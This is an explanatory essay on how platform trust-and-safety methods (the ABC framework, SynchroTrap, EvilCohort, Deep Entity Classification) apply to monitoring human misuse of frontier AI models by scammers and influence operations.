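# What the history of platform trust and safety teaches about monitoring the use of frontier AI models

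## What do platform abuse teams and AI labs each have to watch?

Trust and safety is the function in an internet company that sets rules for using its service, detects violations and acts on them. It took shape at email services, marketplaces and social networks, where small teams removed spammers and trolls after users complained. *Industry Overview*, a history by the field's professional association, TSPA, describes its growth into an industry with thousands of practitioners, who now often advise on products during design. The work differs from ordinary quality control because some people try to defeat it. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (2026) describes a continuing interplay between attackers, such as scammers and harassers, and defenders, including child safety hotlines, the police and companies' own moderators.

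The companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, now run abuse teams like those of the platforms. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, both publish reports on the abuse they find, and both have hired people from platform trust and safety. Dave Willner belonged to Facebook's original team of moderators and wrote the company's first systematic content policies before becoming OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, according to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's short biography, *Dave Willner*. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, Jacob Klein, previously built the trust and safety organisation at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, according to RSA Conference's *Jacob Klein*. These careers help to explain why the labs use the platforms' vocabulary, but they don't show whether the platforms' methods work as well on a chatbot.

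### Four steps and the people who take them

The work has four steps: set a rule, detect a possible violation, decide whether it is one, and act.

TSPA's *Key Elements of a Trust & Safety Team* treats the policy staff who write the rules and the enforcement staff who apply them as the core of trust and safety. In a young company, one employee may do both jobs and may keep no record of the decisions.

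Detection starts from signals, which are observable facts that shift the odds that an account or action is abusive, such as a complaint from another user or a device that forty accounts share. Since no staff could read everything on a large service, engineers build classifiers, programs that score content, accounts or actions for the likelihood that they break a rule. A high enough score can trigger a penalty automatically. Less certain cases go to human reviewers, who work in the operations department or for an outside vendor it manages, according to TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles*. Reviewers also clear false positives, the legitimate users and actions that a classifier has flagged. The company responds to abuse by warning the user, removing the material or blocking the account.

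A reviewer typically judges one post or account at a time, while threat intelligence investigators trace an operation across accounts and outside evidence and try to identify who runs it.

Moderation work is shifting from people to AI systems. Meta announced in March 2026 that AI systems would replace its outside moderation vendors, according to *How do Tech Companies Work* (Stamos, 2026), a lecture for a Stanford course on trust and safety. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, warned that such systems still remove legitimate satire and journalism and miss harmful posts whose makers have adapted.

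The same four steps appear in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025). A usage policy sets the rules. Classifiers, which are themselves Claude models, each check live conversations for one type of harm, and people review part of what they flag. Anthropic can then warn the user or close the account. It can also add instructions that steer the model's answer while the model is still generating it, or stop the answer altogether. Social networks mostly lack this option and usually act on posts that are already in circulation.

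Anthropic's investigators look for misuse that its classifiers miss, and some of their leads come from outside the company. One case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) began with a tip from OpenAI about recidivism, the return of a banned operator. Anthropic followed up and found an account generating Kenyan political posts in batches of exactly 50, with instructions to make them look like spontaneous public comment. It removed the account and built new detections based on the operator's methods. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company routinely feeds such findings back into its classifiers, policies and product design.

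### Actor, behaviour and content

A defender can look at who is acting, how they act, or what they produce. Camille François, then at the network analysis company Graphika, gave this division its usual name, the "ABC" framework, in *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019). She was writing about influence operations, which are organised attempts to sway public debate while hiding who is behind them. According to Brookings' *Camille François on COVID-19 and the ABCs of disinformation*, the framework has since informed how many of the largest technology companies handle disinformation.

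Manipulative actors know what they are doing and hide who they are and what they intend. A rule about actors applies regardless of what they say. In August 2019 Twitter barred state-controlled media from buying advertisements, after investigations showed that Chinese state outlets had used them against the protests in Hong Kong. The equivalent on a chat service is establishing who holds the account. Anthropic tied three Claude accounts to named Iranian propaganda institutions, partly because the users kept mentioning their employers and roles in conversation.

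Deceptive behaviour covers the techniques that let a few people pass for many. When Facebook removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said the reason was that the operators had coordinated behind fake accounts, not the content of their posts. Facebook called this coordinated inauthentic behaviour, meaning networks of accounts that work together under false identities to mislead people. On a chat service, the equivalent can be a single operator with many accounts. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a program that requested fabricated news in fixed batches of 15 headlines and three full stories.

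Harmful content is material that a reviewer can judge from the item itself. Pinterest, for example, bans content promoting false cures for chronic illness, regardless of who posts it. A comparable item from a chat service is a fake New York State Bar membership card. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how scammers posing as lawyers used ChatGPT to generate one.

Most operations involve all three, and defenders may discover them years apart. In September 2014, a set of Twitter accounts spread news of toxic fumes from a chemical accident in Louisiana. Officials soon recognised the content as a hoax. The accounts' coordinated behaviour became clear later. Technology companies and the US government took a few more years to confirm the actor, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" in Saint Petersburg that ran the accounts. François observed that regulators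 focus mostly on content because anyone can see it, whereas platforms hold most of the evidence about actors and behaviour.

OpenAI has adapted the scheme to its own service, and its February 2026 report sets out scam cases under "Actor", "Behavior" and "Completions". A completion is the text or image that a model returns. The change of word matters because completions include much that no audience sees. The operators of a romance scam that OpenAI called "Date Bait" used ChatGPT to write advertisements. They also used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking staff, analyse their accounts and draw up daily reports estimating how much money each victim had left to give. A social network would have seen the advertisements but little of this internal work.

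The lab can see little of what happens to text after it leaves the chat. According to Brookings, Alexandre Alaphilippe proposed adding a D, for distribution, to the ABC disinformation framework. A one-to-one chat does not distribute text to an audience, and the scammers' posts, messages and advertisements travelled through other companies' services.

### Who the lab's "user" is

On a social network, the account is the natural unit of enforcement, even when its user lies about who they are. People reach a frontier model by several routes, and on most of them the person making a request may not be the account holder. Many of these routes run through an API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model.

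| Channel | Who holds the account with the lab | Who makes the requests |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | A person who signs up | Usually the same person |
| Direct API | A developer or company | Its staff, or its programs |
| Product built by another firm | The firm that built the product | The firm's own customers |
| Proxy service | The intermediary's operator | Many users hidden behind its accounts |

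Even on the direct API, the account holder may not be the person using the model. Criminals whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a stolen API key belonging to one of their victims. An API key identifies the paying customer, so the activity appeared under the victim's account.

When another firm builds a product on a lab's model, the lab may see only one large customer, even though thousands of people use the product. OpenAI addresses this with safety identifiers, scrambled codes that the firm attaches to each request so that OpenAI can tell end users apart without learning their names. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these codes but does not require them. Firms still have a reason to use them. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, an entire organisation that sends no identifiers can lose access to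 certain models because of suspicious activity, whereas if it sends them, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. The firm must then keep that person from returning under a new code, according to OpenAI's *Safety checks*.

The end users of an API customer's product may be the ones who need protection. The "Date Bait" scam used several ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, and its automated part talked with the men the scammers were defrauding. An investigator who assumed that abuse always comes from the end user would have mistaken these victims for the abusers.

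Monitoring large organisations is also complicated because many of them use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an arrangement that lets these customers keep the activity logs in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems search the logs for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, whose own staff review them and decide what to do.

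An intermediary can be legitimate. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a commercial gateway that can pass codes identifying end users to several labs. The kind of proxy service listed in the table withholds that information, so the lab sees only the intermediary's accounts and has to infer who is behind them.

### New abuse and more of the old

Emerging misuse is abuse for which no rule or classifier yet exists. When known abuse grows in volume, the company already forbids it and has some means of spotting it, and the difficulty is keeping up. Romance scams are known abuse, since they long predate AI and OpenAI's policies prohibit fraud. AI seems to have let the "Date Bait" operators handle more targets at once. Their own messages suggest they were handling hundreds at a time, though OpenAI could not verify that figure.

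Abuse teams sometimes look for behavior that no written rule prohibits. In 2019, three years after Russia's campaign around the 2016 US election, François pointed out that no major platform's terms of service explicitly prohibited governments from running covert influence campaigns. The people investigating these campaigns had come from cybersecurity, and the written policies had not caught up with their work.

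In other cases an existing rule covers the abuse, but the detector misses it. Platforms have long compared uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material, using a digital fingerprint called a hash. As Stamos notes, a newly generated image has no entry in the database, so the comparison finds nothing. He cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks such material, which counted 13 AI-generated abuse videos in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. The policy team already knows this kind of abuse, but it is a new problem for the engineers who maintain the matching system.

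A company can handle higher volume with more computing power and more reviewers, but someone has to notice a new kind of misuse before anyone can write a rule or train a classifier for it. That can be hard at an AI lab, where each request may look harmless on its own. Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example of conduct that may appear to break the rules only when many requests are viewed together.

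### The argument over the comparison

The proposal that AI companies should learn from platforms is nearly as old as ChatGPT. Gahntz (2023), in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*, conceded that content moderation was "still awful" but argued that AI companies need not start from scratch, and suggested that they publish how often they reject prompts and why. Vykhrest (2025), in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, drew on her time in TikTok's safety teams to urge, among other things, monitoring for new patterns of harm. Stamos (2026), in *AI Safety Part I*, argued that trust and safety has decades of operational experience with problems that the AI safety field "is just discovering". All three writers know the work well, and Vykhrest and Stamos come from the profession whose expertise they recommend.

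Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argued that a model cannot reliably refuse misuse because it lacks the context. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email whose harm lies in the page it links to, and the model has no access to that page. They wanted most defences placed downstream, such as in email scanners. But they also said that a lab running its own model can review an account's past queries to identify malicious use, and they considered this far easier than building safety into the model. The investigator has perhaps hundreds of requests to judge by, and sometimes a real attack to compare them with. Narayanan and Kapoor added that developers had disclosed too little for anyone to know how well such monitoring worked.

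The objection is that the services work differently. A social network carries posts from one user to many others, and the way they spread is itself evidence. Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, by a former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, recalls that a misinformation classifier might rely mostly on how fast and in what pattern people were resharing a post, and very little on its content. A conversation between one person and a model produces no resharing, so the essay concludes that labs must depend far more on content, which platforms had found the easiest kind of signal for adversaries to get around. Carozza and Nossel, both members of Meta's Oversight Board, favour the comparison in *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (2025), but they also note a difference: platforms mainly judge what users may post, while disputes over chatbots centre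 on what the company's own product tells the user.

In *Generative AI Regulation Can Learn From Social Media Regulation*, Appel (2024) compared generative AI with social media on 21 features and found them alike on 12, including that both record what users do and both moderate content. She judged most of the differences to be matters of degree for regulation. Some features matter more than others for catching abusers, though. One of the nine differences is whether the service connects its users to one another, and that connection produces the resharing patterns whose loss Forum AI regrets.

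Forum AI acknowledges that OpenAI and Anthropic have found their own behavioural signals, both in individual accounts and across the whole service, and use them to detect coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The remaining disagreement is about how much a defender who cannot see an audience react can learn from an account's history and its links to other accounts.

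## How did platforms find spam rings and fake-account networks?

A fake-account network is a set of accounts that one operator runs and presents as unrelated people. A network that sends spam is called a spam ring. Any single account may look ordinary, with a believable name and photograph, so a reviewer who sees one profile at a time has little evidence that it is fake. Platforms made progress by comparing accounts to see whether they acted at the same moments, connected from the same machines or registered in the same way. Much of the published work dates from 2011 to 2021, and engineers at the platforms wrote a good part of it, using records that outside researchers rarely see.

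### The Facebook Immune System

In March 2011, Facebook ran 25 billion automated checks a day, and as many as 650,000 a second at peak. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) described the software, which ran checks every time a user read or wrote something on the site. When a check had to finish before the user's action went through, it took less than 50 milliseconds, so that the site still felt responsive.

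A check began with features, which are measurable properties of an action, such as the sender's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection). Classifiers used the features to score the action, and analysts wrote rules that chose a response based on the scores. One sample rule sent a private message containing a link to the recipient's spam folder if one classifier scored it above 0.41 for signs of a fake account and another scored it above 0.74 for bad links. Other rules could block an action, ask users to prove who they were, or disable the account. To find out whether a rule worked, Facebook could leave it switched off for a small group of users and compare them with everyone else. For example, it could see whether people rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labelled as unwanted.

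The data from each check also fed into later checks, at three speeds. Simple counters, such as how often a link had appeared on one channel in the past hour, updated within 10 to 15 milliseconds. More complex calculations about IP addresses and links took 5 to 10 seconds. Once a day, Facebook processed all the previous day's activity to calculate, for instance, how many different people had posted a given link. The counters could detect a sudden burst almost at once. The daily totals came later but used so much data that attackers had more trouble adapting to them.

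Stein and colleagues designed the system around what they called the adversarial cycle, which has four phases.

| Phase | What happens | Who controls it | What the defender wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | The abuse runs unnoticed | Attacker | A shorter phase |
| Detect | The defender has noticed and is preparing a response | Attacker | A shorter phase |
| Defence | The response is working | Defender | A longer phase |
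| Mutate | The attacker has noticed the response and is looking for a way round it | Defender | A longer phase |

The attack phase lasts from the start of the abuse until the defender recognises it, and this time is the detection lag. The detect phase lasts from recognition until effective action, and this time is the response lag. After the mutate phase the cycle starts again, and it can repeat indefinitely. Facebook therefore aimed to make each round cost the attacker more than it earned.

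User reports and searches for unusual patterns shortened the attack phase. Engineers shortened the detect phase by letting new classifiers and features load without restarting anything. They lengthened the defence phase by hiding their response from attackers. A suspected phisher could still see the messages the account had sent, but the intended victims could not. Engineers lengthened the mutate phase by choosing features that were hard for the attacker to change.

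One phishing attack shows the cycle. Phishing means tricking people into handing over their passwords, here through messages that linked to a fake page. The attacker sent the first messages from a small set of accounts. When recipients entered their passwords, the attacker used their accounts to message their friends. Within a couple of hours the attack was growing exponentially. Facebook's system detected it in hour 8 and responded immediately. Facebook then improved the response so that it returned the stolen accounts to their owners, and the number of messages fell as the attacker ran out of accounts. Because attacks can grow this fast, Stein and colleagues would sometimes rather use a rougher classifier today than wait until tomorrow for a better one.

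The preference for features that are hard for attackers to change came from experience with an earlier series of phishing attacks. The messages were easy to filter at first because their subject lines were predictable. When the attackers changed the messages, text filters became less useful, so Facebook added spam reports from users and features based on IP addresses. Attackers could reword a message with almost no effort. A slide in *Protecting the Graph* (Stein, 2011), a conference talk given the same spring, made a similar point: "Domains & URLs are cheap. Text is cheaper!" Connecting from many different addresses was harder, because it required networks of infected computers or proxy servers. Facebook defeated that particular attack after adding the new features.

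Facebook chose features for its classifiers by how much they improved accuracy, as an ordinary machine-learning project would, but also by how long they would stay useful once attackers had reason to change them. A feature's usefulness depended on the attack. IP addresses didn't help detect malicious software on a victim's own computer, because the software connected from the same address as the victim. In those cases Facebook relied mainly on spam reports from the victim's friends. If a basic classifier found many of a user's messages suspicious and many friends also marked them as spam, the system treated the user's machine as infected.

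### What Twitter's suspensions revealed

Facebook's engineers described their own defences, whereas outside researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, measured Twitter's. For *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* (Thomas, Grier and colleagues, 2011), they collected about 12 million tweets containing links each day for seven months, for a total of 1.8 billion tweets from 32.8 million accounts. Twitter had suspended 1.1 million of these accounts, which had sent 80 million of the tweets. Using the suspensions as a guide to spam gave the researchers far more to study than blacklists of known bad links would have, because only 8% of the suspended accounts' links appeared on such lists.

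The method assumes that suspended accounts belonged to spammers, so the team checked this assumption. They judged that 93% of the accounts did, and the other 7% had engaged in aggressive marketing or following.

*Suspended Accounts in Retrospect* reports that Twitter suspended 77% of the spam accounts within a day of their first tweet. Thomas's doctoral dissertation, *The Role of the Underground Economy in Social Network Spam and Abuse* (2013), puts the share suspended within three days at 92%. The median spam account sent 13 tweets and had two followers. Because spammers had so little time to build an audience, 52% of the accounts named strangers in their tweets to reach them, and 17% used trending topics.

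These figures cover only the accounts that Twitter caught. The team also examined accounts that were still active and judged 6% of them to be spammers that Twitter had missed. Six percent of the remaining 31.7 million accounts is about 1.9 million. Twitter had suspended 1.1 million, so it had caught only about 37% of the spam accounts in the sample. Current figures have the same limitation. Meta told the UK Parliament that it had acted on about 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025, and that its automated systems had found 99.9% of them before any user reported them. That percentage is a share of the fake accounts Meta found, so it doesn't measure how many Meta missed.

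Suspending accounts quickly also did not end the campaigns behind them. Large operators treated lost accounts as an ordinary business expense. Thomas and his co-authors grouped accounts and tweets into campaigns with automated rules, checked the groups by hand and studied five of the largest. Together these five used 145,000 accounts, or 13% of the spam accounts, and sent 22% of the spam tweets. One pharmacy campaign used 2,200 accounts to send 130,000 tweets in a single day. Another campaign lasted all seven months and used 16,000 accounts to promote products sold through Clickbank, a marketplace that pays commissions to people who bring in customers.

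### A market in accounts

Spammers no longer had to create their own accounts and could easily replace lost ones by buying more from specialist suppliers. In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues studied this underground market for fraudulent accounts on Twitter and other services.

For his dissertation, Thomas bought accounts from the merchants to learn how they automated registration. He used the patterns he found to build a classifier that could recognise such accounts at registration, before they had contacted anyone. He argued that platforms should focus on disrupting this supply, because the same stock of accounts was used for scams, phishing, malware and political attacks. His findings also show that the amount attackers must spend to get around a signal can change. Facebook's engineers had considered IP addresses expensive for attackers, yet all but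 one of the merchants Thomas followed for longest kept finding new addresses to register from, an expense that a merchant can spread across many customers.

The market also served political operators. Thomas, Grier and Paxson, in *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, analysed an attack that used 25,860 fraudulent Twitter accounts to send more than 440,000 tweets. According to the dissertation, the attackers bought the accounts from suppliers that also served spammers, and the accounts had been mostly silent in the month before. Login location also distinguished them from legitimate users in the same discussions. Only 1% of the spam accounts' logins came from Russia, compared with more than 56% of legitimate users' logins.

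Some suppliers appear to have kept accounts in reserve. In the seven-month Twitter data, 56% of spam accounts began tweeting the day they were created, but 12% stayed silent for more than a week. A platform that acts only after an account misbehaves cannot catch these accounts while they are silent.

### SynchroTrap: accounts that act together

Once a network becomes active, its size can expose it. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) presented SynchroTrap, a program that Facebook used to find groups of accounts doing the same things at about the same times. In one case, 450 accounts uploaded photographs advertising diet pills over a week, in waves and from a handful of IP addresses. A random set of 450 normal accounts uploaded photographs at scattered times and from many addresses.

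Cao and colleagues thought that economic constraints push an operator's accounts into doing the same things at roughly the same time. An operator has a limited number of machines, often rented or infected ones that may soon go offline, and has to run many accounts from each. Customers also set deadlines, such as a certain number of likes within a certain number of days.

SynchroTrap works in five steps.

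1. It records each action as three facts: the account, the time, and an object that the action involves. The object is either the target, such as a page that the account liked, or the IP address that the action came from.
2. It looks for matches. Two actions by different accounts match if they involve the same object and fall within a set time window, for example one hour.
3. It calculates how similar each pair of accounts is over a longer period, such as a week.
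4. It discards pairs whose similarity is below a threshold and joins the remaining pairs into clusters.
5. It discards small clusters. Facebook's security team set the minimum at 200 accounts, because above that size almost every account in a cluster turned out to be malicious.

The similarity score is the number of matched actions divided by the number of distinct actions that the two accounts performed between them:

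similarity = matches ÷ (actions by A + actions by B − matches)

The subtraction keeps each match from being counted twice, once for each account. Suppose account A liked 10 pages in a week, account B liked 12, and 8 of the likes match. The score is 8 ÷ (10 + 12 − 8) = 8 ÷ 14, or about 0.57. With only one match, it would be 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.05. Facebook kept its real threshold confidential, but Cao and colleagues tested the program's speed with thresholds of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. A score of 0.57 would pass the two lower thresholds, and 0.05 would pass none. Two colleagues who both like a band's page after lunch would therefore not be flagged unless their actions matched repeatedly.

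The clustering step can group two accounts that don't resemble each other, because if A resembles B and B resembles C, all three go in the same cluster. This helps when an operator uses different accounts in overlapping shifts, but it also means that one mistaken link can pull in an innocent user. Facebook therefore cancelled a flagged account's action only if it matched at least one action by each of the other accounts in the cluster.

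Facebook had more than 600 million daily users at the time, so there were about 180 quadrillion pairs of users, too many to compare. SynchroTrap therefore compared only accounts that shared a target or an address, and it divided the work into overlapping periods of time so that many computers could share it.

Facebook ran the program on five kinds of activity on Facebook and Instagram. In August 2013 it found 1,156 campaigns involving more than two million accounts.

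| Activity | What the accounts had in common | Campaigns | Accounts | Confirmed malicious on review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking Facebook pages | The page | 201 | 730,000 | 99.0% |
| Following on Instagram | The account followed | 531 | 589,000 | 99.7% |
| Installing Facebook apps | The app | 74 | 164,000 | 100% |
| Uploading photos to Facebook | The IP address | 29 | 120,000 | 100% |
| Logging in to Facebook | The IP address | 321 | 564,000 | 100% |

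The last column gives precision, the share of flagged accounts that were abusive, which Facebook's security team estimated by reviewing random samples. Precision was high, but so many accounts were flagged that, if the samples were representative, about 9,000 of those flagged for likes and follows were not confirmed as malicious. Facebook reduced the effect of errors by first asking large groups of flagged accounts to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs. This leniency allowed between 5% and 15% of the accounts to come back, and they were caught a second time.

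Facebook's other systems had missed 555,000 of the 730,000 accounts that SynchroTrap flagged for page likes. For every type of activity, they had missed at least 70% of the accounts it flagged. The older systems mostly looked for sudden changes in one account's behaviour, so they could easily miss an account that kept a steady pace, even if a thousand others kept the same pace on the same targets.

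Many of the accounts belonged to real people, so a platform cannot simply delete every account in a cluster. Facebook's reviewers classified a sample of the accounts that had installed malicious apps. They found that 28.6% were fake, while operators had taken over 42.9% with malicious software and 21.4% by deceiving their owners. All the percentages in this breakdown are fourteenths, which suggests a small sample, so the proportions are only a rough guide.

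SynchroTrap did not work in real time. Daily comparisons took a few hours, and combining a week's results took about 15 hours more. However, Facebook could use the addresses, browser details and targets that SynchroTrap uncovered to build faster classifiers for the next attack. Cao and colleagues also proved that only a limited number of accounts could act on one target without being grouped, however many the operator owned. This proof has little practical value, because in their own example of one-hour windows over a week, the limit is a 50-digit number. The stronger protection is economic, since a campaign that avoids synchronized activity costs more to run and earns less.

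### LinkedIn: clusters at registration

SynchroTrap needs a history of actions, and accounts have usually done some harm by the time they have one. LinkedIn looked for groups of fake accounts as soon as they registered. *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016), a conference talk, describes how the company first grouped accounts that shared one or more characteristics and then scored each cluster as a whole as benign or malicious.

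Xiao, Freeman and Hwa (2015) scored each cluster of accounts with a classifier that used statistics on what its members had typed into their profiles, such as names, email addresses, and companies or universities. *Multiple Accounts Detection on Facebook* (2018) adds that the method used the IP addresses and registration dates in LinkedIn's data. Statistics on the whole cluster matter because a pattern may be visible only when accounts are compared. Thirty people who sign up from one university on the same afternoon will normally have different styles of email address. If all thirty addresses follow one template, a program probably wrote them, even though each address would look legitimate on its own.

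Scoring the cluster also protects legitimate groups. Accounts that share an address or date are only grouped for inspection, so a class of students who join on the same day can still receive a benign score. LinkedIn also scored each individual sign-up attempt for the risk of abuse and admitted low-risk ones right away, according to a company statement quoted by Social Media Today.

### EvilCohort: accounts that share machines

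Platforms can also link accounts by the machines that log in to them. In *EvilCohort*, Stringhini, Mourlanne and colleagues (2015) studied a large webmail provider whose spammers often worked through botnets, networks of infected computers under one person's control. The provider usually suspended a spamming account within a day if only one IP address had used it, but spamming accounts used by many addresses could survive for up to a week.

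Stringhini and colleagues looked for accounts that shared many IP addresses with one another. A botnet has a limited number of machines and accounts, so its machines keep logging in to the same accounts. Two strangers may each use a dozen addresses in a day, but they are unlikely to use the same ones. Flagging every account with many addresses would also have caught ordinary people, who move between home, office and phone. In one day of the provider's data, 32% of the accounts that this rule would have flagged had sent no spam, even with a cut-off of ten addresses.

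EvilCohort first lists which addresses connected to which accounts in a day and keeps only the accounts with more than ten addresses. It then links each pair of accounts that share addresses, giving more weight to links with more shared addresses. Finally, a standard algorithm for finding communities in networks divides the accounts into groups whose members are more strongly linked to one another than chance would produce. With the same cut-off of ten, the share of mistaken detections fell from 32% to 1.7%.

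In the one-day test, the high cut-off meant that EvilCohort found only about 10% of the accounts that the provider already knew to be heavy spammers. It was useful mainly for finding accounts the provider did not know about. Over five months it flagged 1.2 million accounts in 17,803 groups, and 41% of these had sent no email that the provider's filters recognised as spam on the day they were flagged.

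Stringhini and colleagues put possible mistakes at 1.9% over the five months, but their test was generous because it counted a whole group as malicious if at least 10% of its accounts were known heavy spammers. They also inspected 100 randomly chosen groups by hand and found signs of automation in every one. In one group, each username consisted of two dictionary words and a four-digit number.

EvilCohort needs only a record of which account connected from which IP address, and when. It doesn't use message content and can flag accounts that have posted nothing, so it may interest services that have no public activity to monitor. Unlike SynchroTrap, it doesn't require the accounts to act at the same time. However, it can mistake users of an anonymity service such as Tor for a botnet, because they all appear to connect from the same few addresses. The operator has to recognise those addresses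 and exclude them. The method also cannot distinguish fake accounts from stolen ones.

### Deep Entity Classification: an account's connections

By the late 2010s, Facebook's remaining problem was the accounts that had got past all its other defences. An operator can make an account's age, country or number of friends look normal. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a classifier built around facts about other people's accounts, which are harder for the operator to control. For example, an operator can decide how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many all of its friends send.

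The classifier used more than 20,000 features of this kind for each account. It followed the account's connections to friends, groups, devices and IP addresses, then followed the connections of those, and summarised what it found. To fake such a feature, an operator would have to control most of the surrounding accounts as well. If the operator tried to connect to large numbers of real users instead, many would reject the request, and Facebook could see the rejections.

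The classifier had so many features that it needed more examples than human reviewers could label. Xu and colleagues first trained it on tens of millions of accounts with rough labels, which came from user reports, simple rules and earlier attacks. They then trained it on about 240,000 accounts that people had reviewed, half of them abusive. A check found that 90% to 95% of the rough labels were correct, which is accurate enough for initial training but not for punishing anyone.

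The team tested the new classifier on accounts that had already passed Facebook's early checks. At 95% precision, it found half of the abusive accounts, while a version trained only on rough labels found 22%. A conventional classifier, which looked only at each account's own behaviour, could not reach 95% precision.

Half of the accounts in this test were abusive, far above the base rate (the share of accounts on the real service that are abusive). A low base rate makes high precision harder to achieve, because there are many more legitimate users to flag by mistake. The result from Facebook itself is therefore better evidence. Reviewers checked samples of the accounts flagged there for a month, and precision never fell below 97%.

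Facebook also measured the new classifier's effect on the service as a whole, which few published studies of abuse detection can do. Each day, reviewers labelled a random sample of 20,000 accounts to estimate prevalence, the share of accounts that were abusive, including those every system had missed. Prevalence averaged 3.8%. Adding back the accounts that only the new classifier had caught raised the estimate to 5.2%, so the classifier had reduced the number of abusive accounts by about 27%. This assumes that no other system would have caught those accounts a little later. If other systems would have caught some of them, the lasting effect was smaller.

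The connections also seem to have been hard to fake in practice. Facebook had previously seen attackers adapt to new detection systems within hours. More than two years after the new classifier launched, Xu and colleagues, most of whom worked for the company, had received no reports of attackers adapting to it, and its performance was steady over the month they measured. Running it took 0.7% of Facebook's computing power worldwide, but the accounts it removed had been using even more, so it saved computing power overall.

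### Accounts that do almost nothing

Shared devices still exposed fake-account networks in 2026. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes the removal of more than 500,000 accounts and pages that used AI-generated pictures to find victims for gift-card fraud. The accounts claimed to be in many countries, but a small number of devices ran a disproportionate share of them. The operators also put coded strings in their posts, apparently to track how each campaign performed.

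The same report describes a much less active network. Meta disabled more than 575,000 Facebook accounts, most of them created in Pakistan, that had posted little or nothing and made few connections. SynchroTrap would have had little or no activity to match, and Deep Entity Classification would have had few connections to follow.

The remaining clues lay in how the accounts had been created. A script had made them in bursts, and unspecified details of their registration distinguished them from real people's accounts. Their names were also wrong. A program had apparently assembled them from Hindi characters without regard for how the language works, and some were one consonant repeated several times, followed by another. Meta compared this to naming a person "SSSSS KKKKK". Any Hindi speaker would have seen that such names were fake, but a classifier that uses only behavioural data could not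 detect this.

Meta believes the accounts were inventory for scammers, left to age because older accounts look more trustworthy. It thinks one group probably built up the stock for others to use, much like the merchants Thomas had bought from more than a decade earlier, but it could not rule out that a single operator built the stock and planned to use it. Meta disabled the accounts after the supplier had paid for them, and scammers got little or no use out of them. The names may not remain a useful clue, because a name is only text, which Stein had ranked as the easiest thing for an attacker to change. Meta may have to rely more on the registration details next time.

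## How did platforms find covert influence operations?

The methods that catch spam rings work best on large networks. SynchroTrap, for instance, ignored clusters of fewer than 200 accounts. Covert influence operations are often smaller. *Hoodwinked* (Colliver, King and Maharasingam-Shah, 2020), a briefing for the think tank Institute for Strategic Dialogue, lists the 78 networks that Facebook removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour between July 2018 and July 2020. Of these, 46 had fewer than 200 accounts, pages and groups combined, and the smallest had 11.

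Influence operations also relied on paid staff where spammers used scripts. The best-documented case is the Internet Research Agency, the Saint Petersburg "troll farm" behind the Louisiana chemical hoax. A former employee put its staff at 300 to 400, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election*. Staff worked day and night shifts to match American time zones, kept lists of US holidays and faced penalties for copying old posts, so a filter that looked for repeated text or odd hours would have found little. The oligarch Yevgeny Prigozhin backed the agency financially, so it could afford labour that a spammer could not. It cost about $1.25 million a month to run.

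Most of the posts broke no content rule. The agency's Facebook page "Army of Jesus" had more than 216,000 followers, and in late October 2016 it posted that Jesus would always be by their side. On 1 November it posted in capital letters that Hillary Clinton approved of removing God from the Pledge of Allegiance. The next day it went back to posting about religion. Only about 7% of the agency's Facebook posts mentioned Clinton or Donald Trump by name. Real Americans were posting similar things, so a reviewer who judged each post by itself had no reason to remove it.

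### The Internet Research Agency, 2013 to 2017

The table follows the agency's American work up to the day Facebook disclosed it.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Accounts tied to the agency begin tweeting in English at Americans | A Russian reporter, Andrei Soshnikov, works undercover inside the agency |
| April to June 2014 | The agency has a department for the US public, and two employees travel through the United States gathering intelligence | BuzzFeed publishes leaked agency documents on 2 June |
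| January 2015 | The agency first posts on Facebook and Instagram | Neither service issues a specific public warning |
| April to June 2015 | The agency starts buying Facebook advertisements | *The Guardian* and *The New York Times Magazine* publish investigations of the troll farm |
| 2016 | The US department grows to more than 80 people | Facebook reports some Russian-linked threats to law enforcement, while Twitter hears nothing from the government about state operations |
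| January 2017 | The agency remains active after a peak in tweets just after the election | US intelligence agencies publish their account of Russian interference, with only a passing reference to the trolls |
| 6 September 2017 | Facebook announces that it has found about 470 linked accounts and pages | Facebook representatives tell members of Congress that a "troll factory" bought the advertisements |

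Journalists had described the agency more than three years before Facebook said anything specific about it. They had exposed the organisation, but platforms also needed to know which accounts to remove. Only the platforms had the login and payment records that could produce a full list of its accounts.

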